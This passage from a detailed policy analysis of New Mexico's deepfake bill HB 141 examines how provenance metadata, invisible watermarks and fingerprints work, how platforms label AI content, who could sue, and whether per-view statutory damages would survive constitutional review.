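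Hayne correctly described the deadline as one for responding. Clack asked the sponsors to set timelines for takedown requests, which is puzzling unless Clack meant a deadline for the removal itself.

A strict removal deadline would have had its own problems. To decide whether the picture was deceptive synthetic content, the network would have had to judge whether AI made it, whether the coach had really been drinking on the bus, and whether the coach had agreed to its release. A marker could help with only the first. The bill does not require the person complaining to provide evidence or prove their identity, or the platform to notify whoever posted the picture. If platforms had been required to remove content within 72 hours, they might have deleted genuine footage whenever its subject called it fake.

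HB 141 instead gave platforms a reason to cooperate. A platform would not have counted as knowingly spreading a deepfake just for hosting one if it preserved provenance data in good faith, responded promptly to takedown requests, and did not "materially amplify" the content after receiving a request. The network could probably have kept this protection by promptly refusing the coach's request and leaving the picture up, if it stopped recommending the picture to more users. But the bill did not define amplification, and ordinary ranking software might promote a popular post without anyone at the company deciding to. The protection also covered only knowing dissemination, although a person could be liable under the bill for reckless dissemination too.

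### Cameras and phones

The camera rules addressed the opposite problem of how to show that a real photograph is real. The California committee described its state's approach as a plan to label AI content as fake, label much real content as real, and display both labels online. HB 141 followed the same approach. If the team bus had had a security camera that marked its recordings, the coach could have pointed to footage from the trip that carried a record of when it was made and on what kind of device.

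For devices first produced for sale in New Mexico on or after 1 January 2028, the manufacturer would have had to add a hidden marker by default, identifying the manufacturer, the device's model and version, and the date and time of capture. Unlike the AI companies' marker, it would not have needed to include a unique identifier or be difficult to remove. Manufacturers would have had to follow recognized standards where technically feasible.

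The word "first" probably means the rule applied to new models, not every new unit. If so, a phone model that went on sale in 2027 could have stayed in production for years without the marker. Either way, the rule would not have affected phones and cameras people already owned, so unmarked photographs would have remained common long after 2028.

Owners could also have switched the marker off. Someone photographing wrongdoing at work might want to, because an employer could use the exact time and phone model to work out who took the picture. The marker would have been on by default, so most people would probably have left it on. But a platform or viewer could not have treated a missing marker as evidence of a fake, because the photographer might have had an older phone or a good reason for privacy.

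## Would hidden markers identify deepfakes and trace who made them?

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that hidden markers can often identify pictures from mainstream AI services, though platforms still miss many of them. Markers are much less useful for finding the person who made a picture. HB 141 would have required a marker with the company's name and a number for the file, so investigators would have needed the company's records to find the user. Many of the tools people use for abuse would not have had to add a marker.

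HB 141 did not prescribe a marking technique. The main candidates are signed metadata and invisible watermarks. A company can also keep digital fingerprints of the files its system makes, without changing the files themselves.

### Signed metadata

The leading standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft helped found in 2021. Records that follow the standard are called Content Credentials. The group's network has grown to more than 6,000 members and affiliates, according to Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*.

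Suppose the service that made the fake picture of the coach used C2PA. It would have added a record of the tool, the time and any edits to the file, and signed the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone could then use software to check that the signature was the service's and that neither the record nor the picture had changed since. If someone had altered the time, for example, the signature would no longer match.

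A valid signature shows who vouched for a file, but the signer could still be lying. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), stresses that valid provenance data does not prove that content is true.

Signed metadata can hold a lot of detail, but it is easy to lose. It is stored alongside the picture, not in its pixels, so a screenshot doesn't copy it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) also lists resizing, file format changes, uploads and downloads as things that can remove or break it.

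HB 141 required markers to follow the standards of a widely accepted body but did not require a signature, so unsigned formats would arguably have qualified. These include Exif data, which phones and cameras attach to photographs and anyone can easily rewrite. Young and colleagues warn that similar wording in California's law could lead platforms to show people manipulated, unsigned data. Under HB 141, a forger could have changed the date on a genuine photograph of the coach, and a platform might then have displayed the false date as provenance data.

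Signatures would not have fully solved this problem for cameras. Google's Pixel 10 phone and several recent Nikon, Canon and Leica cameras already support C2PA. But Young and colleagues found that a conventional offline camera cannot provide high-confidence provenance data without secure hardware, which HB 141 did not require.

### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's version, which uses two neural networks. The encoder slightly changes the pixels of a finished image, and the decoder looks for the resulting pattern. The developers train both networks to avoid missed watermarks and false alarms while limiting visible changes to the image. They also distort the training images in many ways so that the decoder can find the pattern in altered copies.

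Developers have to compromise because a fainter watermark is harder to see but also harder to recover. A longer hidden message makes the watermark both more visible and harder to recover. Young and colleagues say that robust techniques are lacking for images made only of pure black and white, but HB 141 made no exception for these images.

Google tested a version of SynthID that it offers to partner companies. The researchers altered 10,000 photographs with 30 common changes, including crops, rotations, compression and filters. They set the detector to wrongly flag about one in 1,000 unmarked images. The detector found 99.98% of the watermarks on average, and 98.06% when they combined several changes at their most severe. Seven rival models averaged between 66% and 91%.

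These are Google's own results, and the 30 changes represent everyday use, not a determined attacker. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they aimed to make attacks difficult and expensive. The error rate is low at the setting Google tested, but a social network that checked ten million genuine pictures a day could still wrongly flag about 10,000 of them.

The watermark can also carry a short message. The version Google tested holds 136 bits, enough to give every picture its own number but far too few for a full C2PA record. Reading the message is harder than detecting the watermark. After the everyday changes, the decoder read 99.59% of the bits correctly, leaving about one wrong bit for every two pictures. A single wrong bit turns one picture's number into another's. Google ran this test without error correction, but a company could add some by repeating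 parts of the message. A company would have needed error correction to comply with HB 141, which required a unique identifier in a marker that was nearly impossible to remove.

### Fingerprints

Fingerprinting identifies an image without adding anything to the file. The company computes a short code from what the image looks like and stores the code in a database. When someone later submits a suspicious image, the company computes its code and searches for a close match. Small edits barely change the code, so the search can work even if the image has lost its metadata and watermark. Online services already use this method to recognize known illegal images. It cannot recognize a newly generated image unless someone has stored that image's code.

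The database is also the method's weakness, because it is costly to maintain and produces more false matches as it grows. Gowal and colleagues conclude that a company would have to limit how long it kept the codes. Young and colleagues recommend having a person review possible matches, and see fingerprinting mainly as an aid to manual investigation.

Fingerprints alone would not have satisfied HB 141, because fingerprinting adds no marker to the file. A company could still have kept fingerprints as a backup.

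### What survives, and what people can fake

| What happens to the picture | Signed metadata | Invisible watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone makes an exact copy | Survives | Survives | Matches |
| Someone uploads it to a social network | Often lost | Usually survives | Usually matches |
| Someone crops or compresses it | Often lost or broken | Usually survives, but may weaken | Matches after small changes |
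| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Often survives | Usually matches |

Young and colleagues recommend linking a watermark to signed metadata. The watermark contains a number that leads to a stored copy of the metadata, so software can recover it even after the file has lost it. OpenAI has used both techniques on its images since May 2026, with SynthID as the watermark. It added SynthID to audio in July, and in October it began extending its provenance work to text in the European Union.

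Even combined, these techniques fall short of what HB 141 required. Young and colleagues say that laws calling for markers that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" require something that is not technically feasible. They expect sophisticated attackers to defeat even the best invisible watermarks. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a review of security threats, concludes that no watermark is secure against a dedicated attacker with full access to the system. It also finds that social media platforms routinely strip metadata.

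People can also add a marker where it does not belong. Young and colleagues call this a "reversal" attack because it makes real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. A coach shown drinking on the bus in a real video might try to add an AI watermark to it and then dismiss the video as fake. Young and colleagues rate signed metadata, but not watermarks, as resistant to forgery. HB 141 set no penalty for removing or forging a marker.

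### How often platforms show the markers

Markers help ordinary viewers only if platforms read them and show the result. In October 2025, Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, first tested whether platforms do this. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled only 169, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

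Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues ran a similar test with a wider range of generators for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). They used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, then uploaded them to four platforms. After 24 hours, the platforms had labeled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

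| Platform | Share labeled, March 2026 | Share labeled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| YouTube | About half | 63% |

The two columns are only roughly comparable because the audits used different tools, and the September figures come from eight to 17 uploads per platform. Still, the results suggest that platforms were getting better at this during 2026 without a New Mexico law.

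Results also varied between AI tools. In September every platform labeled the files from Google's Gemini. Instagram and X also labeled OpenAI's files, but TikTok and YouTube did not. YouTube's miss was a single video, so it may not reflect the platform's overall performance. In March YouTube, LinkedIn and Pinterest had labeled everything from OpenAI, according to the IPTC, a standards body for the news media.

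The September test also supports HB 141's ban on stripping provenance data. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded the posts they could and checked the files again. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read. Only TikTok consistently added its own signal to the files. So someone who downloaded one of these pictures and posted it elsewhere would often have shared a file with less provenance data than the original.

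Labels were rarer on deepfakes already in circulation. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts by searching for risky topics, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and for terms about AI. They examined 500 by hand. The searches on risky topics turned up 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 had a platform label. Across the whole sample, the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The study used the European Union's definition of a deepfake, which includes realistic fake places and events, so some of these posts would not have met HB 141's definition of deceptive synthetic content. The study also could not establish why a post had no label. The platform may have ignored a marker, or the file may never have had one.

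A label can also be easy to overlook. In the full collection, the label was directly visible on 60% of Instagram's AI-labeled posts and 82% of YouTube's. On the rest, users had to open the post's description to see it. HB 141 might also have allowed labels that appear only in the description.

### How well the public checking tools work

Several companies now offer the kind of free detection tool that HB 141 required, but the results are mixed. In August 2026, when similar duties took effect in California and the European Union, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for tools from 13 AI companies. Seven did not appear to have a public one, and only one of the others had a tool that recognized all the test images from its own generator.

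Most of these tools also cover only some companies' content. OpenAI's tool looks for signals from OpenAI's own systems. Google's tool covers more because other companies have adopted its watermark. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the tool is open to everyone and covers content from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow. A parent who wanted to check the picture of the coach might still have had to try several tools, but these partnerships are a step toward the broader tool that HB 141 called for.

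Public watermark detectors also carry a security risk, since attackers can use them to check whether their tampering has worked. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards before a company opens a detector to the public. OpenAI strictly limits how many checks a developer can run. HB 141 did not mention such limits.

### From a marker to a person

Torrez said that markers would let law enforcement trace illegal content back to its source. This is accurate if "source" means the AI company. Finding the person who used the company's service would have taken several more steps.

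To find out who made the picture of the coach, investigators would have needed a copy with a readable marker, and then the picture's unique identifier, which the public tool might have had to hide. The company would have had to search its records for the account that generated the picture with that identifier. If the account showed only an email address and an internet address, investigators would have needed another company's records to get a name. They would also have had to show that this person was using the account when the picture was made. The person who made the picture may not be the one who posted it.

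HB 141 did not require AI companies to keep the records that tracing depends on. A company could have given each picture a random number, kept no record of which account it came from, and still complied fully with the marking rule. China's rules, by contrast, require services that generate or edit media with AI to store log information, according to Young and colleagues. HB 141 would have let the attorney general demand documents in a civil investigation, but only those the company had kept. The bill did not extend this power to criminal prosecutions, so investigators in a case like Gallagher's would still have needed ordinary warrants and subpoenas.

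In OpenAI's current system, a marker alone reveals little about the user. For an image with intact C2PA metadata, the company's checking service can return the name of the company that issued the record, the AI model and the time of creation, but not an account name or item number. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for software developers, tells them not to infer "a prompt, account, or individual creator" from a result. The watermark is more likely than the metadata to survive a screenshot, but if only the watermark survives, the result may lack even the model and the time.

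The marker could still have saved investigators some work, since they may not otherwise know which of dozens of AI companies to approach. With it, they could have sent the right company a warrant asking about requests made in a particular minute. If the company kept ordinary logs, it might have found the request from the time and model version alone. This benefit is smaller than the one Torrez described, and it depends on what records each company chooses to keep.

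A company could also put a code identifying the user in the marker itself, since watermarks have room for one. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes embedding user-identifying information that investigators could read after someone misuses a picture. Its premise is that existing provenance standards do not give forensic investigators what they need. But the code would be in every user's pictures, including those of satirists or whistleblowers with good reason to stay anonymous. HB 141 neither required nor forbade such a code, and only barred the public detection tool from revealing it.

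### Fakes that would have had no marker

HB 141's marking rule would have missed several kinds of deepfake, including many from smaller AI services and from models that people run on their own computers. Anyone who controls the software can usually turn off a marking feature that its developer built in. Young and colleagues expect more and more content to come from local devices, where provenance methods are hard to secure. The bill also did not require companies to mark content their systems had made before it took effect.

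People who plan to do harm can choose AI tools that don't mark their deepfakes. In its March audit, Indicator listed this as a separate problem from platforms' failure to read markers. A law requiring markers is harder to enforce against a small app whose operator is abroad or anonymous than against a well-known company.

The Gallagher case, which involves alleged "undressing" tools, illustrates most of these limits. Investigators searched Gallagher's home more than five months before HB 141 would have taken effect, so the bill would not have required a marker in any image they found there.

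If the same events had happened a year later, HB 141's effect would have depended on which apps were used. It is unclear whether Polyverse, the only app named in reports on the case, had more than two million monthly US users. If it had fewer but licensed its image generator from a covered provider, its contract would have required it to mark the images. If its developer had built it on a freely available model, HB 141 would probably have required nothing.

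Even a readable marker would not have shown whether an image depicted a real child, which can matter under New Mexico's possession offense. HB 141's marker would have recorded that an AI system made or altered the image, but not which photograph the user had started with. Content Credentials can include small copies of the source material, which could help answer that question, but the bill did not require them.

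### What a missing marker means

Nobody could safely assume that a picture without a marker is genuine. It may have come from an older AI model or a tool that adds no marker, or it may have lost its marker when it was compressed, cropped or converted to another format. OpenAI warns users of its checking tool that content may have come from OpenAI's systems even when the tool finds nothing.

If half of 1,000 suspicious pictures online are AI-made and platforms label 61% of the fakes, as in the September upload test, then 195 fakes stay unlabeled along with the 500 genuine pictures. More than a quarter of the unlabeled pictures are then fake. At the 33% rate that Rijsbosch and colleagues found for deepfakes on risky topics, the share rises to 40%. A missing label therefore makes a picture somewhat more likely to be real, but a school that cleared or dismissed the coach on this basis would be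 taking a serious risk.

Labeling some fakes can also make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label, according to studies cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues.

One possible answer is to mark genuine content as well. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that the only way to deter people from removing metadata is to treat its absence as suspicious, which works only if all content has it. HB 141's camera rule was only a partial step toward that. The article also notes that the approach assumes a stable, fairly centralized online environment without adversaries, but people who spread malicious deepfakes are adversaries.

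### The case for partial marking

Supporters of marking can reply that a rule can be useful without catching every fake, because many people who make deepfakes are not experts. A student who wants to embarrass the coach might use a popular AI app and post the result directly to Instagram without thinking about provenance data. Young and colleagues expect linked metadata and watermarks to help investigators against unsophisticated adversaries or hobbyists, but expect advanced attackers, such as national governments, to defeat every current technique.

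Mainstream tools can also cause serious harm. Grok, for example, made sexualized pictures of women and minors. In the September 2026 test, Grok's image and video both had Content Credentials, and Instagram, TikTok and X all labeled them.

By then, however, much of the industry was already marking its output. *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reported Google's figure of more than 100 billion images and videos watermarked with SynthID. *AI Watermarking* (2026), a review of the technology and policy, still described marking as limited but growing, and most common for images. Fifteen of the 17 files that Rijsbosch and colleagues generated in September had detectable machine-readable signals. HB 141 would therefore have changed less at the large AI companies than at the platforms, which were still removing signals and failing to label about two in five uploads.

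Partial marking helps most when the harm depends on deception. If parents learn that an AI system made the picture of the coach, they have good reason to stop believing it, and the coach may keep the job. A label does much less for someone depicted in a fake nude, because viewers may share the picture even if they know it is fake, and it can still humiliate the person.

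## What could a person shown in a deepfake do under the bill?

HB 141 would have let a person shown in a deepfake ask a large platform to take it down. The person could also have sued anyone who spread the deepfake while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it was likely to do harm. The right to sue did not depend on hidden markers, so it would have covered a fake made on a home computer as well as one from a large AI service. A winning plaintiff could have claimed $1,000 for every view. The resulting sums would have been so large that courts would probably have cut many of them, and few individuals could have paid them.

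### What the plaintiff had to prove

If the coach sues the student who posted the fake picture of the coach drinking on the team bus, the coach must first prove that the picture was deceptive synthetic content. This means that AI made or significantly altered it, it realistically shows something the coach did not do, the coach is identifiable and did not consent to its release, and a reasonable person would believe it. A surviving marker could settle whether AI was involved. The coach would need other evidence, such as a witness from the bus, to prove that the drinking never happened.

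The definition covers only "conduct", which is a weak point. A fake nude might show someone standing still, and a cloned voice contains only speech. The bill's exemption for satire and news refers to a person's "speech or conduct", so a defendant could argue that "conduct" alone leaves speech out. A court would probably have rejected that argument, because the bill expressly covers audio and speaking is something a person does.

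The requirement that a reasonable person would believe the content leaves a bigger gap. Suppose a student posts a fake nude of a classmate with the caption "made with AI". The picture can still humiliate the classmate, but nobody who reads the caption would think it is real, so the classmate would probably have had no claim under HB 141. The same problem could arise if an AI assistant publicly replied to a user's request with a sexualized picture, since readers could see the request. Torrez had listed nonconsensual sexual images of adults among the harms he wanted to address.

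The coach also has to prove dissemination, which the bill defines very broadly. It includes posting the picture publicly, texting it to one person or handing over a print. Under the bill's text, someone who made a deepfake and showed it to nobody would have owed nothing. However, Torrez described a right to sue over "production and dissemination", according to the Albuquerque Journal, and KUNM reported that victims could claim damages from creators.

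An AI company might have counted as a disseminator, because it sends the picture to the user who asked for it. The person shown would then have had to prove that the company knew of or recklessly disregarded the likely harm, which is difficult when software handles each request automatically. The bill ruled out the defense that an AI system "acted autonomously", but it still required proof of the defendant's state of mind.

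The coach would have to prove that the student knew or recklessly disregarded that spreading the picture was reasonably likely to "harass, entrap, defame, extort or otherwise cause financial or reputational harm", but would not have to prove that any harm followed.

### Friends who reshare a fake

The bill's test concerns the likely harm and does not require that the defendant knew the content was fake. The sponsors' announcement suggested such knowledge was required, describing liability for people who "knowingly disseminate malicious synthetic content", according to NM Political Report. The Daily Lobo also wrote of people who "knowingly reshare" deepfakes.

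Suppose a parent believes the picture of the coach is real and forwards it to 12 other parents as a warning, knowing that this will damage the coach's reputation. Under the bill's text, that is enough for liability. A parent who sent it to the school principal and asked for an inquiry could also have been liable, because the bill exempted law enforcement activity and legal proceedings but not complaints to a school or an employer.

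A friend who forwarded the picture with the message "look at this ridiculous fake" would have had a better defense, because the recipients would have had no reason to believe the picture was real. So the bill could have treated someone who knew the truth more leniently than someone the picture had fooled. Its drafters could have avoided this by also requiring that the defendant knew the content was fake or recklessly disregarded whether it was. That change would also have made the bill easier to defend under the First Amendment.

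### Parody and news reports

A video with the words "AI parody" across the screen would normally have fallen outside the definition, because a reasonable person would not believe it. An absurd video might have fallen outside it even without a label. In June 2026, Law360's *Deepfake Mocks Judge Spearheading Judiciary Deepfake Rule* described an AI video that portrayed a New York federal judge as a maniacal Nazi who had sent an executive to prison "for being a Republican". Few reasonable viewers would take that for real footage.

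Subtler satire would have been riskier, because the maker's comic intent would not have been a defense if reasonable viewers believed an unlabeled fake, such as one of a mayor giving a silly but plausible speech. Someone who cropped an "AI parody" label out of a convincing video and reposted it could also have been liable for the new version, even though the original was lawful.

The bill exempted satire, parody, criticism, commentary, teaching, scholarship, research, education and news reporting, but only where a reasonable person would not believe that the content accurately represented the person's speech or conduct. Such content mostly needs no exemption, because it does not meet the bill's definition of deceptive synthetic content. The exemption did not protect satirists and reporters when they need it most, which is when someone might believe what they show.

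A court might still have given the exemption some effect, since judges try not to treat part of a statute as pointless. It could have applied the definition to the picture alone and the exemption to the whole report. Suppose a television station shows the picture of the coach under a banner reading "fake". The picture by itself would fool a reasonable person but the broadcast would not, so on this reading the exemption would protect the station.

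It would not protect a station that showed the picture while reporting that nobody yet knew whether it was real. That is ordinary journalism, but a reasonable viewer might well believe the picture. A station that checked the picture carefully and wrongly concluded it was genuine would be in an even worse position. It would know that its report was likely to harm the coach's reputation, and careful checking would not count in its favor under the bill. With an audience of 50,000, damages could have reached $50 million.

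### Fake recordings of politicians

HB 141 had no separate rule for public figures. If someone spread a fake recording of a candidate for mayor accepting a bribe, the candidate could have sued on the same terms as the coach. This would have filled a gap in the state's 2024 election law, which does not cover municipal races.

A candidate's lawsuit for damages under HB 141 would have been unlikely to finish before the vote. The 2024 law lets a depicted candidate ask a court to stop a violation, but HB 141's section on lawsuits mentions only damages and attorney fees for the winner. The bill left other legal remedies available, so a candidate might have sought a court order on another basis.

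Some election fakes would not have fitted the bill's test of harm well. A recording in which a candidate appears to give supporters the wrong voting date could mislead thousands of people without causing the candidate financial loss or much harm to their reputation. But a politician could have threatened to seek damages of $1,000 per view from critics who shared a recording they believed was real. The First Amendment's extra protection for speech about public officials would have been a serious obstacle to such a case.

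### Consent to making a deepfake

Under HB 141, a depicted person's agreement to the making of the content or to its "nonpublic dissemination" would not have been a defense. For example, if someone let a partner make a fake intimate picture of them and send it to one friend, that agreement would not have protected the partner from liability for later posting the picture online.

An influencer who had agreed to be a brand ambassador for the underwear company EBY sued it over an AI-made video that showed her partly nude, according to Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake*. Under HB 141, her agreement to promote the brand would not by itself have defeated her claim. The company might have relied on the exemption for lawful sales of goods or services with the depicted person's "commercially obtained full consent". The bill did not define full consent, so the result would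 probably have depended on whether her contract covered this kind of video.

The consent rule also conflicts with the definition. Content counted as deceptive synthetic content only if someone disseminated it without the depicted person's consent. If the coach let a colleague show the picture to the team's other staff, that private sharing would seem to fall outside the definition. Yet under the bill, consent to private sharing was not a defense. The sensible reading is that consent covers only the sharing the person agreed to, and a short amendment could have made this clear.

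### Takedown requests and privacy in court

A depicted person could have used a platform's takedown form before suing, while suing, or without suing. The platform could have refused the request, but its refusal would not have prevented a lawsuit against the person who posted the deepfake. A request would also have created a record that the platform knew about the content.

The bill did not require a plaintiff to ask for a takedown, and it did not reduce damages if the plaintiff delayed. A plaintiff could therefore have gained $1,000 for each extra view by leaving the deepfake up. This incentive could matter to someone suing a wealthy defendant, though most victims would want the deepfake removed at once.

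Suing over a deepfake can bring it more attention, so the bill would have let judges protect a plaintiff's privacy. A judge could have allowed the plaintiff to use a pseudonym in public filings and required both sides to remove identifying details or file documents under seal. The judge could also have kept intimate images in the court's custody during discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence. These protections would have been at the judge's discretion, and they would have helped less if many people had already seen the deepfake.

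### How the damages add up

A winning plaintiff could have recovered attorney fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 "per view of or instance of interaction with" the deepfake. If the coach lost $70,000 in salary because of the picture, the per-view amount would have been larger from the 71st view. Actual damages would have been larger mainly when only a few influential people saw a deepfake, such as a company's board that dismissed its chief executive over it.

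| How far the deepfake spreads | Views | Damages at $1,000 per view |
|---|---|---|
| A group chat of 12 people | 12 | $12,000 |
| A local audience | 4,000 | $4 million |
| The median for deepfakes in the September 2026 audit of four platforms | 160,000 | $160 million |
| A viral clip | 1,000,000 | $1 billion |

The bill's text makes the damages "equal to" the larger sum. KUNM reported them as "up to" $1,000 per view, which would have let a judge award less. Torrez defended the damages as a deterrent and called them "a steep and heavy price to pay".

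Statutory damages, such as a fixed sum, can help plaintiffs when actual damages are difficult to prove, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Limits to Congress's Statutory Damages Authority* (2022). A victim of a fake nude may suffer badly without losing any income. But beyond some point, raising the sum adds little deterrence. A student with $2,000 in savings, for example, has little more reason to fear a judgment of $1 billion than one of $1 million.

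The bill also left unclear how to count views and interactions. It did not define a view, so the parties could have argued about whether to include replays, automated accounts and people who scrolled past after a second. If 4,000 people watched a clip and 500 of them liked it, the plaintiff could have claimed $4 million for the views alone, or $4.5 million by counting the likes as interactions. Many private messages have no view count.

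The bill also left unclear which views a defendant had to pay for. Its formula covered views of the deepfake and did not limit them to those the defendant caused. The parent who forwarded the picture to 12 people might have owed $12,000, or $1 billion if the picture had a million views elsewhere. A judge would probably have chosen the smaller figure, but the text offered no clear basis for doing so.

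### Lawsuits over other violations

The right to sue was much wider than the sponsors' descriptions suggested. Any "person who contends that there has been a violation" of the act could have sued, not only people shown in deepfakes, and the violation did not have to involve spreading a deepfake. For example, someone could have sued an AI company for leaving the marker off a picture of an empty mountain valley, or a phone maker for omitting the capture time from photographs.

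The damages formula does not fit those cases. The valley picture shows no people, so there are no views of deceptive synthetic content to count, and the plaintiff has probably lost nothing. A court might have dismissed the case for lack of injury. If it did not, the plaintiff could have won attorney fees and little else, and the possibility of collecting fees might have encouraged lawyers to look for technical mistakes.

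The formula could have produced very large damages when a technical violation involved a deepfake. For example, if a platform's compression software accidentally stripped the marker from the picture of the coach, a million people might have seen the picture. If the marker met the bill's definition of system provenance data, the platform would have violated the ban on removing such data. The coach could have sued over that violation and claimed $1 billion without proving that the platform knew or recklessly disregarded anything. The protection for platforms that hosted deepfakes in good faith might not have helped, because it covered only knowing dissemination.

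A company could have replied that the lawsuits section is about disseminating deepfakes, as its heading indicates, and that its damages are available only for that claim. The sponsors probably intended this. They could have made it explicit by letting only a depicted person sue, and only for a violation of that section.

In the state courts' analysis, Hayne did not raise this problem or the size of the awards. Hayne predicted more cases, without estimating how many, and found no significant issues for the judiciary apart from the workload.

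### Would courts have allowed the full sum?

The US Constitution forbids states to take property without due process of law, and courts have read this as barring excessive damages. The main test comes from the Supreme Court's *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway Company v. Williams* (1919). An Arkansas railroad had overcharged two sisters 66 cents each, and each won a $75 penalty, more than 100 times her loss. The court upheld the awards. It held that a penalty is unconstitutional only if it is obviously unreasonable and so harsh as to be "wholly disproportioned to the offense".

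The justices judged the penalty against the public interest in uniform fares and the railroad's "numberless opportunities" to overcharge, rather than against the sisters' loss. New Mexico could have made a similar argument about deepfakes, which are easy to make and share. But in *Missouri Pacific Ry. Co. v. Tucker* (1913), the court had struck down a Kansas law that set damages of $500 for any overcharge on oil shipments, however small. That case is a weaker precedent against HB 141 because the railroad had no safe way to challenge the official rate in court first.

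Neither case settles whether a modest sum per violation can become unconstitutional when multiplied thousands of times. The Supreme Court has not decided that question, according to the Congressional Research Service, and federal appeals courts disagree. Some have held or suggested that the total can be unconstitutional even if the amount per violation is acceptable, while others have suggested that only the amount per violation matters.

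The closest comparisons involve automated phone calls, for which federal law sets damages of at least $500 per call. In one case, damages for 3,242,493 calls came to $1.62 billion, which the trial judge found obviously unreasonable, according to the law firm Severson & Werson. The judge cut the award to $10 per call (Orrick, 2019), or about $32 million. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the reduction in 2019.

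The Ninth Circuit took a more cautious approach in 2022. A jury had found that ViSalus, a seller of weight-loss products, made 1,850,440 unlawful calls, and the damages came to $925 million. In its opinion, attached to ViSalus' *Application for Extension of Time to File a Petition* (2023), the appeals court told the trial judge to reconsider the total but stressed that such awards would be unconstitutional "only very rarely". The relevant factors it listed include the award to each plaintiff, the total, the defendant's culpability, and whether the violation was substantive or technical.

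Klotz (2024) explains in *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue* that the trial judge then put off the constitutional question. The judge ordered a claims process and expected no constitutional concern if 15% or less of the award, about $139 million, was claimed. Klotz, a lawyer at O'Melveny & Myers, complains that the judge did not explain this threshold.

Another trial court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, did apply the Ninth Circuit's factors in *Montera v. Premier Nutrition Corporation*. Buyers of a drink called Joint Juice had won a false advertising case and sought $83 million, or $500 for each of 166,249 units sold. Their actual losses were just under $1.5 million. In March 2025 the judge called the $83 million "grossly punitive" and awarded a tenth of it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Joint Juice Consumers Awarded $8.3 Million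 in False-Ad Damages* (2025).

These decisions on total awards would not have bound New Mexico's courts, but they suggest how a judge might have reasoned. A $1 billion award for a viral deepfake would have been hard to defend. Thousands of people shared the money in the phone cases, while HB 141 would have given it all to one plaintiff. The bill's rate per view was also twice the federal law's rate per call. A cut as deep as the one the Eighth Circuit approved would have reduced the $1 billion to $20 million, and one as deep as the Joint Juice reduction would have left $100 million.

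Judges would have been more likely to uphold smaller awards. Someone who deliberately spreads a fake nude to ruin a former partner is far more culpable than a company whose customers never signed the right consent form for its calls. A judge might have let the former partner keep $4 million for 4,000 views, but reduced the same award against a parent who honestly believed the picture of the coach was real.

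Klotz wants courts to borrow from the rules on punitive damages, which juries award to punish a defendant. The Supreme Court has suggested that punitive damages of more than four times the actual loss may be close to the constitutional limit. For a coach who lost $70,000, four times the loss would be $280,000. Courts disagree about whether those rules apply to statutory damages, and the Ninth Circuit declined to apply them directly.

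A recent New Mexico case shows how large these totals can become. In October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, according to AFP's *Judge orders Meta to pay $25 bn to New Mexico* (2026). The jury had found more than 43 million violations, so the penalty averages less than $600 for each. Meta plans to appeal, according to International Business Times' *Meta Hit With Record $25 Billion Penalty in New Mexico* (2026). Because the penalty is owed to the state by one of the world's richest companies, the case is weak evidence of what a private plaintiff could win from an individual.

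The legislature could have reduced the constitutional risk by limiting awards in the bill. The Congressional Research Service describes several ways Congress has done this. Copyright law lets a court award between $750 and $30,000, and the federal lending law caps the total in a class action at $1 million or 1% of the defendant's net worth, whichever is less. HB 141 had no cap, no range and no list of factors for a judge to weigh.

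### Collecting the money

If the picture came from an anonymous account, the coach would have had to sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order the platform to hand over its records. The records might lead only to a false name, a shared internet connection or someone in another country.

Even a known defendant may have little money. A $4 million judgment against a student who has $2,000 would bring in about $2,000 at first, and perhaps a share of the student's future wages. The right to attorney fees would not have helped much either, because the same defendant would have had to pay them. A lawyer who is paid only from what a client recovers would have had little reason to take the case.

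Plaintiffs would have looked for defendants with money, such as platforms, AI companies, broadcasters and employers. Some of these defendants might have settled weak claims rather than risk a very large award. Victims suing ordinary people might have done better with a fixed sum like the $10,000 in HB 401, which more defendants could have paid.

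## What penalties could the state seek?

HB 141's penalty of $15,000 per violation could have been tiny or ruinous for a company, depending on how a court counted violations. The bill would also have added a year in prison for felonies committed with generative AI, including many that don't involve deepfakes.

### Investigating a company

If the attorney general suspected that a large image service was leaving out its hidden markers, the office could have sent the company a civil investigative demand, a written order to produce documents or answer questions under oath. The office would not have needed a judge's approval or a pending lawsuit. It could also have sent a demand to anyone else likely to have relevant documents, such as a business that licensed the company's system.

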